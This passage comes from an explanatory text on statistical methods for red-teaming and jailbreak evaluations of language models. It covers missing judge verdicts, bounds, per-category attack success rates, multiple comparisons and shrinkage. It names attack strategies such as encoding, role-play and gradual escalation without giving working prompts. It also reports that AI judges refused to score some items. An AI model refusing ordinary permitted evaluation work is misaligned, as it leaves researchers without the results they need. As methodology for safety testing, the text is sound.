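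Claude declined the same two items for every model, so no model had an easier set. The averages still cover only the four items that Claude was willing to score. On those, the team's own model averaged 9.00 and its closest rival 9.75. If the two missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, the six-item average would be between 6.3 and 9.3 for the team's model and between 6.8 and 9.8 for the rival, so either could be ahead. The team's main claim about safety comes from a separate test with 218 requests and doesn't depend on these scores.

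A panel of judges can also fail to produce a verdict. Shang and colleagues used the majority vote of three AI judges and excluded responses without a majority from their headline results. They had checked a panel of five on 243 human-labelled samples, and it produced no winning label for 17 of them. Sixteen of those were for the question of how deeply the agent had recognised a risk, which has four possible answers and was also the question people agreed on least. On the 66 samples where the panel did produce a label for that question, it matched the human label 68% of the time, or 55% if the 16 ties count as misses. There were no ties on the question behind the main results, which was whether a sample was safe or unsafe.

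Proprietary models sometimes refuse to act as judges. They refused so often to rate the harmfulness of Timm and colleagues' draft requests that the team chose open-weight models instead. Using models that refuse less avoids gaps in the verdicts, but the tester still has to check whether those models judge accurately.

Sometimes a whole attack is left out, not just a single run. Maple and colleagues excluded one attack from their analysis because of the judge. The denominators for the remaining attacks were still complete, but the average no longer covered the attack that was hardest to judge. They also replaced invalid attack prompts, which was less risky because they did it before any model had responded, so the results couldn't influence the choice.

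### A reporting rule

The tester should write down what counts as unusable before she sees any results. Otherwise she may be quicker to exclude runs that contradict her expectations, even without meaning to. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that they set their exclusion rule after a pilot, which was too late. The rule excluded any result from a judge that gave the same verdict on identical prompts less than 90% of the time. On the task where judges rated the coherence of a summary, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points with this exclusion and 15.8 without it. They published both figures and acknowledged that the rule makes their largest effect look larger.

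She should then report the number of unusable runs for each cause, condition and model. If 10 of 100 runs are unusable, five could come from each condition, or all 10 could come from the attack condition. Only the second pattern suggests that the attack itself makes runs unusable.

Technical faults need the same treatment in every condition. If the tester reruns empty responses only in the encoded condition, she gives the attack extra attempts, and a rerun that happens to succeed raises its success rate. Setting the same maximum number of reruns for every condition and counting the first usable response prevents this. Repeating more than the faulty run can also be safer. In another part of their study, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items in batches of fifty, and one batch came back eight answers short. They repeated the whole batch because a gap in the middle would have matched every later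 answer to the wrong item.

Finally, a report should give the attack success rate with all missing runs counted as successes and with all of them counted as failures, next to the rate that excludes them. This takes two extra divisions and no new data.

### When the bounds are too wide

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. If 20% of runs are missing in each of two conditions, the range for the effect is 40 percentage points wide, which is too wide to show whether most attacks work. The extremes are also often implausible. In the example, 60% of the other runs succeeded, so it would be strange if all ten missing runs had failed.

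If the model responded and only the verdict is missing, the best remedy is for a person to read and label the responses. Ten are quick to read, and each label narrows the bounds by two points. This won't help with empty responses or answers that experts have already failed to classify.

For those, the tester can state an assumption about the missing runs and show how the result depends on it. If q is the share of missing runs that would have succeeded, the encoded rate in the example is:

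(24 + 10q) / 50

The encoded rate equals the plain rate of 50% when q is 0.1, so the encoding raises the measured rate if at least two of the ten missing runs would have succeeded. A reader can judge that claim more easily than a range from −2 to +18 points. The tester might also argue that q is probably between 30% and 90%, which is half to one and a half times the observed rate. The encoded rate would then be 54% to 66%, and the effect 4 to 16 points, before allowing for sampling noise.

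A more detailed assumption uses what she knows about each missing request. In the paired example, the model answered the plain version of nine of the ten missing requests. Suppose that, among the complete pairs, the encoded version succeeded on 14 of the 16 requests whose plain version the model answered and on 10 of the 24 whose plain version it refused. If the missing runs had followed the same pattern, about eight would have succeeded, giving an encoded rate of 65% and an effect of 15 points.

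None of these assumptions can be tested with the remaining data, so they have to be justified by the reason the results are missing. If the judge declined to score ten answers because they contained explicit instructions, most were probably successes and a high q is reasonable. If the model returned ten empty messages on the first run and on every rerun, the attacker got nothing from them, so q should be zero and the encoding has lowered the measured rate by two points.

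## Results broken down by category

Many evaluations report separate rates for each type of harm, attack or language, because developers want to know where a model is weak. Each split leaves fewer requests behind every rate. Ten missing runs are a minor problem in a test of 264 requests but a serious one in a category of 24. Splitting the results also makes it more likely that at least one rate will look striking by chance.

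### Eleven categories in the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues published rates for their eleven categories of harm, pooled across the eight models. Each baseline comes from 24 requests sent to each model, or 192 responses, so readers can recover the counts from the percentages. The intervals below are Wilson intervals that treat the 192 responses as independent.

| Category | Unsafe plain responses | Baseline | 95% interval | Under attack | Gap (points) |
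|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 0.5% to 4.5% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 1.8% to 7.3% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 5.6% to 13.7% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 4.4% to 11.9% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 2.9% to 9.3% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 9.8% to 19.7% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
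| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 7.7% to 16.7% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 13.0% to 23.7% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 13.0% to 23.7% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 9.8% to 19.7% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 15.2% to 26.6% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Sexual content is the only category in which the models look safer under attack, by 2.64 points, and chance in the plain responses alone could easily account for that gap, since the baseline has a margin of about 5.7 points either way. For violent crimes, the attacks would still have added 12 points even if the true baseline were 4.5%, the top of its interval. The rate under attack lies above the whole baseline interval in seven categories and inside it in the last four.

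The real uncertainty may be larger, because all eight models received the same 24 requests. If one model answers a request, the others are probably more likely to answer it too. If the correlation between models were only 0.1, the 192 responses would carry as much information as 113 independent ones, and the margin for sexual content would grow to 7.4 points. Using the same requests with and without the attack reduces the uncertainty in the gap, because an unusually mild request raises both rates and its effect partly cancels out. Readers can't tell which effect is larger without the results for each request. The intervals also don't account for the judge's errors, which may vary by category.

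The gap is generally largest in the categories with the lowest baselines, with a correlation of −0.91 between baseline and gap. Success rates under attack vary by only 8 points across categories, while the baselines vary by almost 19. Maple and colleagues attribute the pattern to attacks having more refusals to bypass in the categories that models refuse most often. Chance also contributes, because any luck that lowers a baseline raises the gap by the same amount. But if the responses are independent, chance accounts for only about an eighth of the variance between the baselines, so it can't be the main reason.

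### One model in one category

For a single model, each baseline is based on 24 responses, so one response moves it by 4.2 percentage points. MLCommons withholds these results. Child-safety experts had advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it, but MLCommons decided to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error. It couldn't calculate adequate margins, partly because the judge returns only a yes or no, so any margin would reflect sampling noise but not the judge's uncertainty.

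Other tests have even fewer requests per category. The set of 160 requests by Chu and colleagues has ten in each. If a model answers 8 of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the model might answer half of such requests or nearly all. Arawjo's program evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

In Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, the conversation test includes five attacks for most combinations of model and category. The rates for these combinations can therefore only be multiples of 20%, and one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks, so all five may come from a single conversation and may not be independent. Conley and Chang put these rates in an appendix and tell readers to treat them as hypotheses. In their main results they pool the 15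 models, which gives 75 attacks for each category they plot. The highest rate, for conversations about murder, is 61%, with an interval of about 50% to 72% if the attacks are independent.

### Eleven chances of a false alarm

Suppose an attack has no effect in any of eleven categories, and a tester runs a separate significance test in each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will come out significant is:

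1 − 0.95^11 = 43%

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. It grows quickly as testers divide the results further. Testing eight models in eleven categories means 88 tests, and about four of them will be significant by chance even if there are no real differences. A tester who tries breakdowns by harm, attack and language has run the tests for all three, even if she publishes only the most interesting one.

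The highest and lowest rates are also usually exaggerated. If a model answers 40% of requests in each of eleven categories, and a test has 24 requests per category, the measured rates will vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the eleven will be about 56% and the lowest about 24%, a gap of 32 points between categories with the same true rate. With 240 requests per category, the extremes would be about 45% and 35%.

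In practice categories do differ, but the one with the highest measured attack success rate usually ranks first because of some mixture of a high true rate and bad luck. The bad luck tends not to repeat, so a developer who retrains a model on its worst category and tests it again on new requests will probably see an improvement there even if the training did nothing. To find out whether the training worked, she needs to run the old model on the same new requests.

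### Testing the difference between categories

The MLCommons results don't show that the attacks work better on defamation requests than on hateful ones, even though the gap for defamation is larger than its baseline noise and the gap for hate isn't. The two gaps are only 4.2 points apart, and the noise in the two baselines alone gives that difference a margin of error of about 7 points. The attacks could work equally well in both categories, or even slightly better on hate. When one result is significant and another isn't, often the only reason is that the two estimates fell on either side of a threshold.

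The gaps for violent crimes and sexual content do seem to differ. They are 17.8 points apart, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Picking the largest and smallest of eleven gaps amounts to choosing from 55 possible pairs, but correcting for 55 tests widens the margin only to about 10 points.

That correction matters, as a famous medical example illustrates. The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin on more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the patients who received aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 in a group of almost the same size who didn't receive it. This was overwhelming evidence that aspirin saves lives. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes what happened when the investigators deliberately divided the patients by star sign:

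| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. The investigators had looked at all twelve signs and then grouped the least promising ones.

Testing the difference between the two rows doesn't expose the trick. If the numbers of patients with and without aspirin were about equal within each row, the p-value is roughly 0.02, which looks like evidence that star signs matter. But there are 66 possible pairs of signs, and we would expect chance alone to give about one of them a p-value that low. The test is valid only if the tester chose the categories before seeing the results, or allows for all the choices she could have made.

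Doctors have made this mistake in practice. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, and the results for that subgroup suggested that aspirin didn't protect them from stroke. The US drug regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only and didn't include women until 1998.

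### Cisco's three-point rule

A company can make a similar mistake automatically when it decides whether to release a model. Conley and Chang propose that developers compare each release with the previous one on six slices of the single-message test. Three are the prompt manipulations with the highest success rates, including impersonation and soft paraphrasing. The other three are the worst content types, which were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. If the success rate in any slice worsens by more than three percentage points, the developer could hold the release for review.

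The threshold is three points because that is comfortably above 2.11, the largest 95% margin for any model's single-message rate. That margin is for Amazon's Nova Lite, based on all 2,006 prompts sent to it. The margin for the difference between two versions is about 1.4 times as wide as the margin for one rate, or almost 3 points. The threshold is therefore sensible for a model's overall rate. Even for Nova Lite, a difference would cross it by chance only about 2% of the time.

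The rule applies to slices, though, and Conley and Chang set no minimum number of prompts for them. Suppose a slice has 100 independent responses from each version, and the true rate is 50% for both. The measured rate will worsen by more than three points about 31% of the time. With three such slices that share no prompts, at least one will trigger a review about two thirds of the time, and the rule has six slices. False alarms are less common for models that resist most attacks, occurring about 13% of the time in a slice of 100 if the true rate is 5%. At a true rate of 50%, a slice would need more than 2,100 responses from each version to bring the chance of a false alarm down to 2.5%, which is more than Cisco's entire single-message test of a model used.

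Assuming that the two versions' results are independent may make the rule look somewhat worse than it is, since a developer would normally send both versions the same prompts. If only 10 of the 100 prompts change outcome between versions, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the false alarm rate is 17%.

Conley and Chang could reply that the rule only starts a review, and that an unnecessary review does less harm than releasing a model with a new weakness. That is a fair reason to use a sensitive rule, but staff soon learn to ignore one that calls for a review after most releases. The rule isn't especially sensitive either. If the true rate in the slice of 100 rises from 50% to 60%, the rule will miss the change about 18% of the time.

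When the difference in a slice exceeds three points, the developer could send 500 fresh prompts of the same kind to each version and hold the release only if the difference exceeds three points again. In the 50% example, this second round would cut the false alarm rate per slice from 31% to about 5%, and the developer would still catch about 81% of the ten-point increases. Cisco's own appendix also advises collecting more data on a small cell before drawing conclusions from it.

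### Fewer categories and stricter thresholds

Peto's first remedy is to name, before the trial, one subgroup in which there is good reason to expect a different effect, and to predict the direction of the difference. He warns that naming several in advance can still produce important errors. A tester might predict that an encoding attack will raise the success rate more in a category where refusals depend on recognising particular words. If she finds the predicted difference, it deserves more weight than the same difference found by looking through eleven categories.

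She can still report the others, as long as she gives counts with the percentages and says how many categories she examined. Readers can see from "8 of 10" how little evidence there is, whereas "80%" could come from a thousand requests.

She can also adjust the threshold for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by that number, so with eleven tests a result needs a p-value below 0.0045. Holm's method protects equally well against false positives and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Arawjo cautions that Bonferroni is a poor choice for comparing several models on the same items, because the results of those comparisons are strongly related. His program instead widens the intervals so that they hold for all the comparisons together,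 and it puts models it can't distinguish in the same band.

Any correction for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect. At the Bonferroni threshold for eleven tests, detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes 615 requests for each rate instead of 356. If the responses are independent, all seven of the larger MLCommons gaps pass that threshold when judged against the noise in the baselines. A correlation of 0.1 between models could be enough to make the gaps for defamation and intellectual property fail it.

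Another option is to merge small categories that have something in common. The standard that MLCommons uses has five categories in which the content itself is the harm: hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content. Under that standard, a finished piece of hateful rhetoric can count as practical help even though it contains no instructions. In these five categories, 16% of the plain responses were unsafe and the average gap was 4 points, compared with 7% and 10 points in the other six. Each group has more than 900 plain responses. The difference may partly reflect the rules for what counts as harm. Because someone would only think of this split after seeing the results, MLCommons would have to test it on new requests in its next version.

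### Pulling small categories towards the overall rate

Peto also recommends using the overall result as a guide to each subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own figures. For star signs, that is plainly right. For categories of harm it goes too far, because models do treat them differently. Statisticians have a compromise, called partial pooling or shrinkage, which combines a category's own results with the overall rate and relies more on the overall rate when the category is small. In its simplest form, the tester adds m imaginary requests that succeed at the overall rate:

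adjusted rate = (successes + m × overall rate) / (requests + m)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 10 requests in one category and on 40% overall, and m is 20. The adjusted rate is:

(8 + 20 × 0.4) / (10 + 20) = 16/30 = 53%

With 80 successes in 100 requests, the same calculation gives 73%, because there is more evidence that the category is unusual.

The choice of m is an assumption about how much categories differ. A value of 20 implies that most true rates lie between about 20% and 60%, so the calculation starts by treating a true rate of 80% as very unlikely. If the test has enough categories, the tester can estimate m from the spread of their rates. The eleven MLCommons baselines vary much more than chance would produce if responses were independent, and their spread gives an m of about 28. This is small compared with the 192 real responses in each category, so the adjustment is small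 too. The baseline for violent crimes rises from 1.6% to 2.8%, and the one for sexual content falls from 20.3% to 19.1%.

A hierarchical model estimates the overall rate, the spread between categories and the rate in each category in one step, together with their uncertainty. It can also account for requests or models that appear in several groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers such a framework for AI evaluations, which often have a nested structure and are expensive to run on the most advanced systems. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the HiBayES software to compare methods on question-answering tests and on a test of AI agents. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which can make models appear to differ significantly when they don't. On the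 agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups.

Researchers have begun to use these statistical models elsewhere in AI evaluation. *DEPART* (2026) studied differences between languages across several AI models and benchmarks, where many combinations of language and benchmark had been tried only once. A rate from one trial is useless on its own, but it adds information about the language and the benchmark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was a trial that compared novices who had help from AI with novices who had only the internet. It fitted statistical models that treated its five tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, then used a partially pooled model because it did best in cross-validation,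 which checks how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting.

Shrinkage assumes that there is no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a particular category's rate to be unusually high or low. If engineers had just removed a filter for questions about explosives, it would be a mistake to shrink the rate for explosives towards the average of categories whose filters still worked.

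### When the average hides a weakness

A serious objection to this caution is that a model can have a good overall rate and one terrible category, and its better results elsewhere don't matter to an attacker who cares about that category. Conley and Chang argue that aggregate figures can hide severe failures in particular areas. Across their 15 models combined, five conversation strategies had fairly similar success rates, from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. But within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

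In Grok 4.5's baseline in FAR.AI's test, seven of the 15 answers to plain requests came from the radiological and nuclear group, which contained 36 of the 360 requests. If the 15 answers had been scattered at random, a given group of that size would have received seven or more about three times in 10,000. Chance would rarely have produced this result even if a tester had searched ten such groups for the worst one. Shrinking the group's estimate by adding 20 imaginary requests at the overall rate of 4% lowers it from 19% to 14%, which is still more than three times the overall rate, so shrinkage doesn't hide a weakness with this much evidence behind it.

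Eight successes in 10 attempts don't establish a category's true attack success rate. If categories usually differ only moderately, an adjusted rate of 53% is a better guess than 80%, but someone responsible for a release should also consider what happens if 80% is right. They might wait for the next scheduled test if the category is a mild one such as profanity, but for biological weapons they would be right to restrict the model before collecting more data, because missing a real weakness is the error they most need to avoid.

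The larger test should use only new requests. The original ten were singled out because their success rate was extreme, so including them would bias the new estimate upward. Before writing more, the tester should read those ten requests and the eight answers judged successful, because mild requests or judging errors could explain the high rate. She should also choose the judge and the number of new requests in advance. With 100 new requests, 80 successes would give an interval of 71% to 87% and confirm a severe weakness, while 45 would give 36% to 55%, which includes the overall rate of 40%. Because she is now testing a single category chosen in advance, she no longer has to correct for the other ten categories.
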